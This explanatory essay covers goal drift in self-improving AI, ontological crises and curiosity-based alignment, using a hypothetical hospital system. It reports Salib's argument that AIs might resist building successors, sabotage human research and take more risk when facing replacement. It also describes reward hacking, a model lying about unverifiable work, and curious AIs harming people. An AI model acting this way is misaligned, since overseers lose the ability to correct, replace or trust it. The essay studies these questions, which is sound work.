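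The same result is harder to get for an agent that decides as it goes. Demski and colleagues give an example in which someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and earn $5 instead of $10. An agent prone to such traps would have a reason to change how it makes decisions, even if its goal stayed the same.

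Their most ambitious theorem avoids these traps by assumption. In it, the agent has no reason to interfere with its later self, even though it knows only that its later self will use the same decision rule, not what it will do. However, the theorem allows each rewrite to change the agent's response to just one situation, and it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They expect any realistic theorem about agents that learn to need some limits on rewriting, because the consequences of a permanent change never end, so an agent can't learn from experience whether the change was a good one. The hospital system could test a new scheduling method for a month and then judge it, but no trial period would be long enough for a change that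 will shape every later version.

### How goals could slip away

In a system trained the way present ones are, goals may be much messier than a utility function. The hospital system might have hundreds of separate concerns, such as relieving pain, keeping families informed, respecting refusals, writing good software and getting more computers. While it designed its successor, the concerns that bear on software and planning would be the most active and would shape most of the design, and the wish to keep families informed might have little effect. Human committees do something similar when they write a ten-year plan that covers bed numbers but leaves out the night nurse who sits with frightened patients, even though every member values what the nurse does.

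Practical failures would also reveal some losses but not others. A new version that was bad at planning or short of computing power would run into trouble and repair the fault, but one that no longer cared about families would see nothing wrong. After many generations, the surviving goals might be mainly the ones that help any system succeed. A system could also design its successors around a few strong concerns and drop the rest, or lose values tied to an old way of thinking when it found a better one. Even a goal that every version copied word for word could change in meaning if the concepts behind the words changed.

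The system might notice that its values had changed and approve. Most people today don't regard the rejection of slavery as a corruption of their ancestors' values. A later version of the system could likewise see the loss of an earlier concern as moral progress, and it might sometimes be right. Whether a change counts as value drift depends on what the earlier version intended, and the later version may no longer care about that.

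### Would a system refuse to improve itself?

If passing on goals is so difficult, a careful system might prefer to stay as it is. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that improved AI systems threaten the systems that build them for the same reasons they threaten humans.

Salib imagines a system that was trained to make paperclips and learned to value bending metal. It builds a better system and trains it with the same reward for paperclips. The new system discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. It does better on the reward, but the original system would see it as a disaster because it will use up metal without bending any. The original can't simply copy its real goal into the new system, because training has spread that goal across billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else can interpret.

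This kind of mismatch happens in practice. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world, where each key opened one chest. The AI was rewarded only for opening chests, but chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the useless extra keys before opening the last chest.

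Salib argues that whether a system would improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger of self-improvement, improving itself, and making an improved version share its goals. To see the danger, a system only needs to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Improving itself also requires expert knowledge of machine learning. Building a stronger system with the right goals is harder still, because few of the ways to build a stronger system would give it those goals. Salib therefore expects the abilities to arrive in that order, and predicts that progress will level off near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". In three of the six possible orders, systems learn to pass on their goals before they learn to improve themselves, and could then improve without limit. Salib replies that these orders are likely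 only if passing on goals is fairly easy, in which case humans would probably solve the problem soon as well.

Competition could still push systems to improve themselves against their wishes. Salib thinks they might cooperate better than humans do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might also sabotage human research to prevent anyone from building a successor.

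However, a system that follows Salib's reasoning wouldn't always refuse to build a successor, and the less it could achieve without one, the more risk it would accept that the successor won't share its goal. Suppose the cube maker can make 100 cubes as it is, while a successor would make 300 if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. The cube maker should build the successor if it thinks the chance of a shared goal is above one in three. If its owners are about to replace it and it only has time to make 10 cubes, that threshold falls to one in thirty.

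Some improvements also seem to carry little risk. A system could buy faster chips, add memory or learn more about the world without changing its goals. Salib answers that a much faster mind would face different choices and might develop different priorities, and that building chip factories would attract attention. Running more copies creates conflict if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", because each copy will compete for the metal. These are reasons for caution, but they don't rule out every safe-looking improvement, and a few safe steps might make a system clever enough to find more.

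A reluctance to build successors whose goals can't be checked could also restrain the wrong systems. It's easier to check that a successor wants to count cubes than that it wants to serve what patients care about. Systems with simple, inhuman goals might therefore improve themselves freely, while one with something like human values might hold back.

Finally, people may decide whether a system improves itself, rather than the system. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 was not yet much use for machine-learning research. AI systems now do a good deal of it at Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks that people assign to them. By Salib's argument, a careful system's decision to improve itself would suggest that it expected its goals to survive, but we could infer this only if the system had been free to refuse.

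### Letting goals change slowly

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone can fully solve the problem of goal stability, and he doubts most of the usual remedies. If builders make part of a system unchangeable, the rest may find a way around it, perhaps by persuading or bribing someone to change it. If they appoint one AI to guard another, the guardian needs good motives too. He also thinks human values are too ambiguous and changeable to copy into a machine once and for all.

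Goertzel's alternative is a metagoal, a goal about how the system's other goals should change. One kind of metagoal steers the system towards a state where further rewrites leave its goals mostly unchanged. Another kind, which Goertzel calls moderated goal evolution, lets the goals keep changing, but only at a modest pace. A system could switch between the two, letting its goals evolve only when it understood its situation well.

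The mathematics behind the first kind is the contraction mapping theorem. Treat one round of self-modification as a function F that turns the system's present state x into its next state F(x), and let d measure how far apart two states are. F is a contraction if there is some number c below 1 such that, for every pair of states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

So each round brings any two states closer together. Under fairly general conditions, F then leaves exactly one state unchanged, and the system approaches that state from any starting point. If c is 0.9, two systems that start 10 units apart are at most 9 apart after one round, about 3.5 after ten, and less than a thousandth of a unit after a hundred. The unchanged state is an attractor, in the terms used for the far future. Goertzel applies this to probabilities of states instead of single states, and sketches proofs that a system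 would behave this way on average.

The theorem guarantees that the system will settle down, but not that its final goals will be good. Suppose each rewrite of the hospital system moved its goals a tenth of the remaining way towards cutting costs. That would be a contraction with c at 0.9, and the system's main goal would steadily shift from helping patients to cutting costs. Limiting the pace of change doesn't fix the direction either, and goals that can move one unit per rewrite can be 100 units away after a hundred rewrites. Still, slow change gives people, or the system itself, more time to notice where the goals are heading, which could help a great deal while someone can still intervene.

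### Two models of drift

Suppose every generation has the same chance of passing the goal on intact, and nothing restores a lost goal. If that chance is 99%, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations, and if it is 99.9%, the goal has a 90% chance. Keeping the goal's chance of survival near 90% over 1,000 generations would require each generation to have about a 99.99% chance of passing it on intact.

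A goal is much more likely to last if systems get better at preserving goals as they become more capable. Suppose the risk of losing the goal starts at 1% and halves with every generation. The risks then add up to only about 2%, so the goal has a 98% chance of lasting forever. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1/2 of a percent in the second generation, 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth and so on, the goal will eventually be lost, but it still has a 95% chance of being intact after 100 generations and about 87% after a million. A forecast therefore depends less on how reliable the first rewrite is than on whether the ability to preserve goals keeps up with the ability to change everything else.

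This model treats a goal as either intact or lost. Real goals could also shift gradually, and small shifts can cancel out or be corrected. We can model this by placing the original goal at zero on a line and assuming that each rewrite moves the goal one unit left or right at random. The average position stays at zero, but the spread (standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of rewrites, reaching 10 units after 100 rewrites and 100 units after 10,000.

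Now suppose that, at every rewrite, the system also compares its goal with the original and undoes a tenth of the difference. What remains is nine-tenths of the old distance plus one new random step. The variance, which is the square of the spread, therefore follows the rule

new variance = 0.81 × old variance + 1

The variance levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3, which makes the spread about 2.3. The spread will still be about 2.3 after ten million rewrites. The correction is weak and the copying is no more accurate than before, but the goal stays close to where it started because errors no longer accumulate. Nobody knows how large the random steps or the corrections would be in a superintelligence, though researchers have begun to measure drift in present systems.

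The correction keeps the system near its original goal only if the reference it pulls towards stays fixed. Suppose the reference also moves one unit at random with each rewrite. After 100 rewrites, the spread of the system's goal around the original is about 9.5 units, nearly as large as with no correction. Yet its spread around the reference is only about 3.2 units, so anyone who checked the system against the reference would find a fairly close match and might conclude that the goal had not drifted.

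It is hard to find a fixed reference for checking whether a system's goals have changed. The most flexible versions of Goertzel's proposal deliberately let the metagoal change over time, and even the measure of how much the goals have changed. The hospital's builders could preserve the original goal in writing, but the hundredth version of the system would have to interpret the words with its own concepts. They could instead tell the system to keep checking with living patients, but by then those patients would have spent years in its care, which could have influenced their judgment.

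## How new understanding can change what a mind aims at

Even a perfectly copied goal can stop making sense. Doctors once treated dropsy, a swelling of the body, as a disease, but they now regard it as a sign of several different diseases. If the hospital's builders had told their system to cure dropsy, it could learn modern medicine, keep every word of its goal, and still have to work out what to do.

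Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher, uses "novelty" to mean understanding that is new to a mind and doesn't readily translate into what it already had. Some novelty fits in beside the old ideas, as a new word does, but some changes how the whole mind works. For example, a person who learns to think in probabilities starts to judge rumours, diagnoses and weather forecasts differently. In a series of essays in 2022 and 2023, Benson-Tilsen argued that a very capable mind would keep producing novelty for as long as it ran, which would make its effects on the world hard to foresee.

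### Why a capable mind would keep learning

A mind becomes highly capable by gaining understanding. It can copy some of this from other minds, but a mind that understands far more than anyone around it must have produced the rest itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks that whatever in the mind produced so much understanding will probably produce much more.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that engineers could switch off a mind's learning and keep the mind, and compares the problem to evolution. Evolution produced human brains, but science would continue if human evolution stopped tomorrow, because brains now do the inventing. Similarly, training might produce a network with its own methods of learning, which would remain after the training ended. Engineers might not know where in the network to find those methods, since people can make a thing without understanding how it works.

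Benson-Tilsen also thinks that using knowledge and gaining it are largely the same activity. A chess player who knows to bring pieces out early still has to decide what that means when the natural move blocks a bishop, and learns something about the principle by deciding. Early scribes had signs for whole words, and when a word had no sign, they could borrow the sign for one that sounded like it. Benson-Tilsen speculates that many such small fixes added up to new writing systems. A mind could do this work and keep no trace of it, but he thinks that would be delicate and probably unnatural.

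### Networks that forget

One reader objected that neural networks already work this way. A language model can reason about a problem for many pages, and the numbers that make up the network are unchanged when the conversation ends. If forgetting is so easy to arrange, the reader argued, it can hardly be delicate. Benson-Tilsen replied that people have to do something crucial to human intelligence to perform some language tasks, and that a language model doesn't do it even when it performs those tasks well.

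Participants then discussed long-term memory. Perhaps no existing system was a strong mind in Benson-Tilsen's sense, but memory would be an obvious improvement, and future models might add it to themselves. One participant warned that memory also lets odd behaviour accumulate. Microsoft had shortened conversations with its Bing chatbot for much the same reason.

Since then, systems built on language models have solved open problems in mathematics, often without any change to the network during the work. A system can therefore reach results that no human had reached, at least on one problem at a time, without permanently learning from its own reasoning. This is evidence against the strongest version of Benson-Tilsen's claim.

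However, engineers have found ways to keep what a fixed network discovers. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for the next round. Discoveries accumulate in this collection of programs even though the network doesn't retain them. One discovery sped up some of the basic routines used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23% and cut their total training time by 1%.

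Newer agents keep a record of how their surroundings work. *OntoAct* (2026) describes an agent that learns what each action requires, stores this as short conditions, and checks them against the situation before acting. In seven game worlds with altered rules, it had the highest average score of the methods compared, though it still struggled in worlds that combined several changes. The paper reports the resources used to build this knowledge separately from those used to apply it, so an engineer could plausibly turn off the learning and continue to use the agent.

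Stopping the learning would be harder with the agent in *OPINE-World* (2026), which plays unfamiliar games without knowing their rules or how to win. It keeps a description of the kinds of objects it thinks exist, a set of probabilities, a Python program that predicts what each move will do, and a list of guesses about the goal. Such an agent can't stop learning and keep playing, because it can't make a sensible plan until it has worked out what it is looking at.

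Because these agents have memory, Benson-Tilsen's argument fits them better than it fitted the networks of 2023. But much of what they learn is stored as text and code, which people can read, edit or delete. That protection would weaken if engineers later trained the network on these notes, or if the notes used concepts that no human shared. The hospital's managers would also be reluctant to stop the system from learning when it had to deal with new diseases.

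### Why an observer loses track

Suppose the engineers thoroughly understood the tenth version of the hospital system. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why their knowledge would go out of date. One is that many of a mind's ideas stay open to revision. Mathematicians, for example, repeatedly widened their concept of a function while keeping much of its character, and anyone who had learned only the early concept would misjudge what later mathematicians meant by the word.

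An idea can also take on a new role without changing, just as code that calls a function may behave differently after a programmer rewrites that function. The hospital system might keep its rule against operating without consent, but adopt a theory on which a confident prediction that the patient would agree counts as consent. Engineers who checked the rule would find its wording unchanged.

Different parts of a mind may also represent the same thing differently. The engineers might completely understand the part of the system that recognises patients, while the part that schedules operations uses a different concept of a patient, closer to "occupied bed". They would then be wrong about what the system would do.

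The last difficulty is that the sources of new ideas may be alien. People often understand each other by imagining themselves in each other's place. Someone who sees a neighbour shuffling along with eyes shut and arms out can tell why, because they would walk that way too if their own eyes were shut. This works only when the two minds have enough in common. Most people who overhear specialists in set theory can tell that they are reasoning, but can't check the reasoning or work out what follows from it. With the hundredth version of the hospital system, they would also lack whatever it uses to come up with ideas, so they couldn't guess what it would think of next. Each alien idea would then make the ideas around it harder to interpret.

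We can't infer from this how quickly an observer would fall behind. People can learn some of a system's ideas, as students learn set theory, and an idea they have learned properly is no longer alien to them.

### Knowing the outcome without following the thought

Losing track of a mind's thoughts would matter much less if an observer still knew where they would lead. A chess spectator, for example, could expect Garry Kasparov to win without following his thinking. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this kind of prediction can be possible. If people could establish that a mind wanted only one thing, they would know that it would use every new idea to pursue that thing, however strange the idea was.

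Establishing it is the hard part, and this leads to the question Benson-Tilsen regards as fundamental: what determines a mind's effects on the world? "Everything in the mind and its surroundings" is true but useless, so he wants something that people can know about, that is small enough for them to work with, and that would change the mind's ultimate effects if they changed it.

A file containing the words "serve patients" would direct a mind only if the rest of the system read the file, understood the words, predicted what would serve patients and acted on the prediction. New understanding could change any of these steps without changing the file. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some minds may have no small part that determines their effects.

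In a later discussion, a critic doubted that there is a clean general answer to what determines a mind's direction, just as there isn't one for an ecosystem. The critic added that builders only need a mind they can understand, just as programmers can write programs they can verify even though they can't verify every program. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people may not need to understand most minds. But he replied that a mind, unlike an ecosystem, can aim itself, and that nobody should rely on a feature of a mind without knowing whether the mind would keep it. He thinks some features could last. For example, he expects that however much he changed himself, he would never end up torturing someone pointlessly.

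### Goals about things that don't exist

An ontology is the set of things and states that a mind uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a better ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that learned classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology might not mention them at all.

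People usually handle such discoveries by keeping the old concept for everyday use. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still puts plates on it. Keeping the old concept is harder when it splits into several new ones, as dropsy did.

Suppose 100 patients in the hospital have swelling, 60 of them because of heart failure and 40 because of kidney disease. Another 50 have heart failure without swelling. The hospital can afford either a drug that removes the swelling in all 100 patients but leaves the diseases untouched, or a treatment that cures all 110 cases of heart failure, along with the swelling in 60 of them. The number of cases of "dropsy" that each would cure depends on how the system translates the word:

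| Meaning of "dropsy" | Drug | Heart treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swelling | 100 | 60 | Drug |
| The disease that most often causes the swelling | 0 | 110 | Heart treatment |
| A single disease, which doesn't exist | 0 | 0 | Neither |

More medical knowledge wouldn't settle the matter, because the system already knows which patients have which disease and what each treatment would do. The system could ask why the builders wanted to cure dropsy. If they wanted people to live longer, it should probably choose the heart treatment, but if they mainly wanted to relieve discomfort, the drug might be better. Asking helps only if the builders' reasons don't also depend on a mistaken theory.

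De Blanc proposes finding a translation automatically by comparing how the two ontologies behave. For example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A program looks for a way to translate each new square into the old ones, and each old square into the new ones. In a good translation, the agent can take a square in one ontology, translate it into the other, predict the result of a step there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as if it had never translated anything. The two ontologies should also agree about what the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, the end squares matched the old end squares, the second and fourth matched the old second and third,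 and the middle square counted as about half of each of the old middle ones. If the old squares were worth u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄, the five new squares are therefore worth about

u₁, u₂, ½u₂ + ½u₃, u₃, u₄

The original goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other square 0, so the new values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent walks to the right end. De Blanc considers this the most natural result, but grants that the agent might conceivably aim for the square one short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. If the agent were already at the right end, it would stay there by pushing against the wall under the first reading and step left under the second.

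The translation loses some information. If the agent translates the middle square into the old ontology and back again, it gets the same square only about 28% of the time, because the old corridor had no middle square. Because the method averages old values, the middle square can never be worth more than both of its neighbours, and no new state can be worth more than the best old one. If the hospital system found a kind of health that no earlier medicine could describe, this method could never rank it above the best condition on the old list, even if patients preferred it to anything they had known. That limit would be useful in a system that tends to invent strange goals, but a serious fault in one that should respond to what people come to value.

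De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of ontologies, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses stay the same.

A simpler solution is to define the goal by what the agent senses, because a thermometer's possible readings stay the same when the agent's theory of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since people care about the world and a reading is only a stand-in for it. An agent that wants a certain reading could get it by warming the thermometer instead of the room. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents that revise their beliefs about causes, suggests that we can perhaps assume an agent knows its own utility whatever else it observes. Its results don't need this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a person tasting a meal, but the hospital system can't directly observe how well its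 patients' lives are going.

An agent could also handle the crisis badly. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, describes one system that keeps pursuing its old goals after they have become dangerous, and another that becomes detached from the world and is therefore harmless. A system might also revise its goals in a way that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

### Whether new understanding must bring new values

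If the hospital system wanted to cure dropsy only for the patients' sake, it could learn the truth about dropsy without changing its final goal. It would replace curing dropsy with better instrumental goals. The problem is much worse when the final goal depends on the old theory. "Patient" and "suffering" look like safer concepts than "dropsy", but nobody knows whether they would hold up any better after a hundred revisions of the system's understanding.

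Benson-Tilsen gives some reasons to expect values to change along with understanding. New concepts reveal possibilities that the old goal didn't rank, and someone or something has to rank them. The understanding a mind gains for one purpose will also serve others. For example, scientists who were curious about radioactivity and hoped for abundant energy made nuclear weapons possible. And when only one part of a mind understands a subject, the other parts have to rely on its conclusions without being able to check them fully, which gives that part some power over what the mind does.

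A cautious system might keep its old values and act on a new idea only when the result has a clear meaning in the old terms. It would approve a treatment that cured every patient with swelling, whatever "dropsy" meant, but it would hesitate over both the drug and the heart treatment. Benson-Tilsen sees a dilemma in this option. If a mind fully absorbs a new way of thinking, its values shift. If it keeps the new thinking separate, something else has to use it, and may conflict with the old values. He suspects the answer is to absorb the new thinking and have values that can cope, though he doesn't know what those values would look like.

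The dilemma assumes that values are separate enough from knowledge to control it. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that human values aren't separate in this way. A friendship consists partly of noticing the friend in a crowd, remembering shared jokes, and calling when there is news. Without that knowledge and those habits, only a brief feeling of warmth might remain. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate from its knowledge. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also argues that the values of humans and other animals don't lie only in explicit representations of how good actions and outcomes are. If a system were built like this, learning could directly change what it values, without any crisis to warn an observer.

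Some values are better suited to novelty because they specify a process. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of people who want a parliament to make their decisions. They have a way to settle the budget, and questions that nobody has thought of yet, without fixing the answers in advance. The arrangement lasts only if the parliament can understand what is new. If it can't grasp a powerful technology, people who can will take over its decisions. Even banning a new way of thinking would require police who understood it well enough to recognise it.

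The goal of doing what patients would value on reflection works in much the same way. When "dropsy" turns out to mean several things, the system can explain the drug and the heart treatment to the patients and let them choose. By the hundredth rewrite, many of its choices may depend on concepts that no patient has. If so, the patients' answers will depend heavily on how the system explains those concepts.

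## Whether curiosity would steer a superintelligence, and where

The hospital system has to keep learning about its patients to serve them. But its design might also reward discovery for its own sake, so that it tests a new drug whether or not any patient benefits. For the first few years an observer might not be able to tell these motives apart, because either would lead the system to ask questions and run experiments. In the long run they lead to very different behaviour, and people who argue about whether a curious superintelligence would be safe often don't say which one they mean.

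### Learning because it pays

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Write U for whatever the agent wants more of, a for an action, s for something the agent could observe first, and E for an average over what it doesn't know. Then

value of information = E[max E(U | a, s)] − max E(U | a)

where "max" picks the action with the highest expected result. The agent can expect the amount before the minus sign if it looks and then chooses, and the amount after it if it chooses at once.

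Suppose the hospital system has to pick one of two treatments for a group of patients. Treatment A will give them 60 extra years of healthy life in total. Treatment B is equally likely to give them 100 or 0, which averages 50. If the system has to choose now, it will choose A. If it can first find out what B does, it will choose B when B gives 100 and A when B gives 0, which averages 80. Finding out is therefore worth 20 years, so the system should run a trial that uses up resources worth 5 years but refuse one that uses up resources worth 25.

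Information is worth nothing if it can't change the choice. If A gave 100 years, the system would choose A whatever the trial's result. A trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth 10 years, but one that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because a good result raises B's expected benefit to just 60 years, which is no better than A.

The same knowledge can inform many choices, though. If a thousand similar groups of patients are waiting, and B works the same way in all of them, the trial is worth 20,000 years. A system that expects a long future therefore has a reason to learn a lot early. But once it knows which treatment is better, repeating the trial adds nothing, even if individual results vary widely.

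All of this takes the system's goal as given. Whether knowledge could also change the goal is a separate question.

### Learning for its own sake

Around 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began proposing ways to build intrinsic curiosity into learning machines. In the simplest design, an agent predicts what it will see next and gets a reward that grows with its error, such as the square of the error. This draws the agent to the places it predicts worst. As its predictions about a place improve, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on.

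Suppose this agent is in a room with a television that shows a black or a white screen at random every second. If black is 0 and white is 1, the agent can do no better than predict 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however long it watches. The room also contains a machine whose lights follow a complicated pattern. The agent's error on the lights starts at 0.25 and falls by a fifth with each lesson, to 0.20, then 0.16, then 0.128. After one lesson, the television earns the agent more reward than the lights because its error there is larger, so it turns to the television and never leaves it. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. In the hospital, the television might be a heart monitor with a loose wire.

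Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress, meaning the error before a lesson minus the error after it. The agent now gets a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 from the television, and rewards of 0.05, then 0.04, then 0.032 from the lights. It learns the lights and then loses interest. Its total reward from them can't exceed 0.25, because it can't remove more error than it started with. The agent will eventually stop getting rewards from any subject it can master, which may include people.

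A reward for learning progress can also be exploited. The agent could keep inventing puzzles that are new enough to learn from but useful to no one, and collect a reward for solving each one.

| What the system could study | If it values information as a means | If it earns rewards for prediction error | If it earns rewards for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial that could change a treatment | Worth studying until the choice is clear | Pays while the results surprise it | Pays while its predictions improve |
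| Television static | Worth nothing | Pays forever | Pays nothing |
| An endless supply of useless puzzles | Worth nothing | Pays forever | Pays forever |
| Patients it can already predict perfectly | Worth nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

A system that values information only as a means will study whatever serves its goal and stop when further study no longer helps, so an observer would need to know that goal to predict what the system will do. An intrinsically curious system will pursue whatever meets its definition of "interesting". A small change in that definition is enough to make an agent ignore static instead of staring at it, and none of these definitions refers to people.

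### Musk's proposal

The best-known argument that curiosity would make a superintelligence safe comes from Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports his view that a smarter AI is less likely to wipe out humanity. In a Twitter talk covered by the article, Musk said a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred making an AI curious to programming in a morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

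Musk set out the argument more fully in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, released on Patel's podcast and on Collison's, Cheeky Pint. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk thinks a mind can't do that unless it is curious and continues to exist. He thinks such a mind will want more intelligence in the universe, and more kinds of it. It will also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it can find out only if humanity survives. Musk said Mars is "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks.

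The strongest part of this argument is Musk's claim that getting rid of people would let the AI build only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, while it would lose all the information about how humanity might develop. If people use a millionth of the matter within the AI's reach, removing them would give it only a millionth more of what it already has in abundance, so even a mild interest in people could be enough for it to spare them.

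Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but don't work to spread chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. This is a modest thing to hope for, since chimpanzees are still endangered and had no say in the zones' boundaries.

Patel also doubted that being more interesting than rocks was enough. People would have to compete with whatever the system could make out of them, and he saw no reason why humans should be the most interesting thing available. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would be dull. But Patel pointed out that a system that can build one robot can design others, and it might make a million varieties. The weakest step in Musk's case is that he compares humanity with a slightly larger number of identical robots, when a curious system would compare it with everything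 else it could do with the same planet. Patel granted that such a system might leave people on Earth and give the robots their own star systems.

Musk pairs truth-seeking with curiosity because he thinks a mind with false beliefs won't discover new physics, and a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel brought up the physicists who made real discoveries for the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. They sought the truth in physics, but few people would have wanted them to grow ever more powerful. Musk said that scientists who can't escape a system will do their physics inside it. That seems to concede Patel's point, since it means good physics can serve almost anyone's goals.

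The same gap appears in training. Developers reward a model when its answer passes a check, and models sometimes pass by cheating. Patel imagined a future model that designs a rocket engine in a way no human can verify, and lies about what it has done. Musk said "reality is the best verifier". However, a working engine shows only that the model understands engines, and the model could still deceive people. For this reason, Musk also wants tools that trace a bad thought back to the part of training it came from.

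When Patel pressed Musk on why such a system would care about human consciousness, Musk said that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties", and that trying was better than not trying. He also said it would be foolish to assume people could control machines with a million times more intelligence than all living things. He was still doubtful in July 2026, when, according to Zhao's *马斯克最新访谈*, he told *The Economist* that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time. When the interviewer asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of exploding, he said yes, because he couldn't stop AI and could only try to make a bad result less likely.

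Together, these two replies make the proposal much riskier. Builders who can correct their mistakes can start with a goal that is only probably right. If nobody will be in control, what happens to people will depend on what the system has come to find interesting by then, with no second attempt. Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone either. He told Patel that he would instruct Grok, xAI's model, to remember to expand human consciousness, an instruction it wouldn't need if its curiosity were enough to protect people.

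Musk was still making the argument in October 2026, when he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that truth-seeking and curiosity were the most important principles for making AI safe (Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026, an edited Chinese translation). In a December interview with *Tablet* magazine, also read here in an edited translation (Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026), he still called exploring and understanding the universe the meaning of life, but he emphasised that people should instil freedom of action, thought and speech in AI. He praised the idea, which he had heard years earlier at an AI safety meeting in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, as long as people don't harm one another. He also thought humans should remain as a backstop, because nobody knows how robust digital minds will turn out to be.

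This looks more like an important addition than a change of mind. A system with the goal of maximising human freedom would object to keeping people in cages, however much it might learn that way, while a system that was only curious would not. The two goals would conflict over any experiment that taught the system a lot but deprived its subjects of their freedom, and the builders would have to decide which goal came first.

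### What scientists do to fruit flies

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk's original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He liked the proposal's spirit but thought it wouldn't work, and would be bad if it did. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

Being interested in something is different from wanting it to do well. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. If it made people happy as an experiment, it would presumably move on once it had the result. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very contented rats, learned what they wanted to know, and went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. A reward for learning progress would produce this pattern, because the agent stops getting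 reward from a subject once it has mastered it.

A system that wanted to understand people also wouldn't need many of them. A researcher can use a random sample of 1,000 people to estimate how common a trait is to within about three percentage points, and a sample of a million narrows the margin to about a tenth of a point. Studying the remaining billions would add very little to this kind of knowledge. Alexander suggests that the AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. He himself predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

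That prediction goes further than his argument supports. Some systems can be predicted in detail only by running them step by step, and if human history is like that, a simulation good enough to replace it might take nearly as many resources as leaving people alone. A superintelligence might also want to know what people do when nobody interferes with them, which it can't learn by interfering. And extinction is permanent, so a superintelligence that couldn't foresee its own future questions would have some reason to keep humanity available. But a small reserve, or perhaps even a stock of frozen embryos, would serve that purpose. Curiosity therefore gives a superintelligence a reason not to lose humanity altogether, but no clear reason to keep eight billion people or to let any of them live as they choose.

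Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Trainers can reward behaviour that looks curious and punish behaviour that doesn't, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour. An AI might pass every test, finding lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, while its actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, giving more weight to the ones humans find interesting. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach perfect knowledge by destroying the solar system, because empty space is the easiest thing to know completely.

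In another of his examples, the AI is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It would behave well in training, but it might later ban people from having children because they would complicate what it is trying to understand. A third AI measures interest by complexity. By that measure people are more interesting than moon rocks but less interesting than random noise, so the AI would eventually want to replace people with noise. This is the noisy television problem again, except that the agent is powerful enough to build the television itself. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some dull thing that satisfies them better than people do.

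Alexander acknowledges that training might miss kindness or obedience just as it might miss curiosity, and produce something similar instead. But he thinks near misses are unusually bad with curiosity, because a system that has gone slightly wrong about it may take its subjects apart. Builders would also get less practice with curiosity. They can test obedience every day in systems that do office work, but a maximally curious system would have little use in an office. If they asked it to help make later AI systems safe, it might study insects instead because it found them more interesting.

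Alexander recommends building AIs that follow orders, at least for now. If Musk had an obedient AI, he could order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it started dissecting people. If he made it curious from the start, he couldn't reverse the decision. Choosing curiosity also doesn't avoid Musk's worry about whose morality to program in, because one person would still be choosing the goal for everyone's future. Alexander finds little evidence in practice for Musk's other worry, that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite. He notes that a curious AI could flip in the same way and come to prefer moon rocks to cities.

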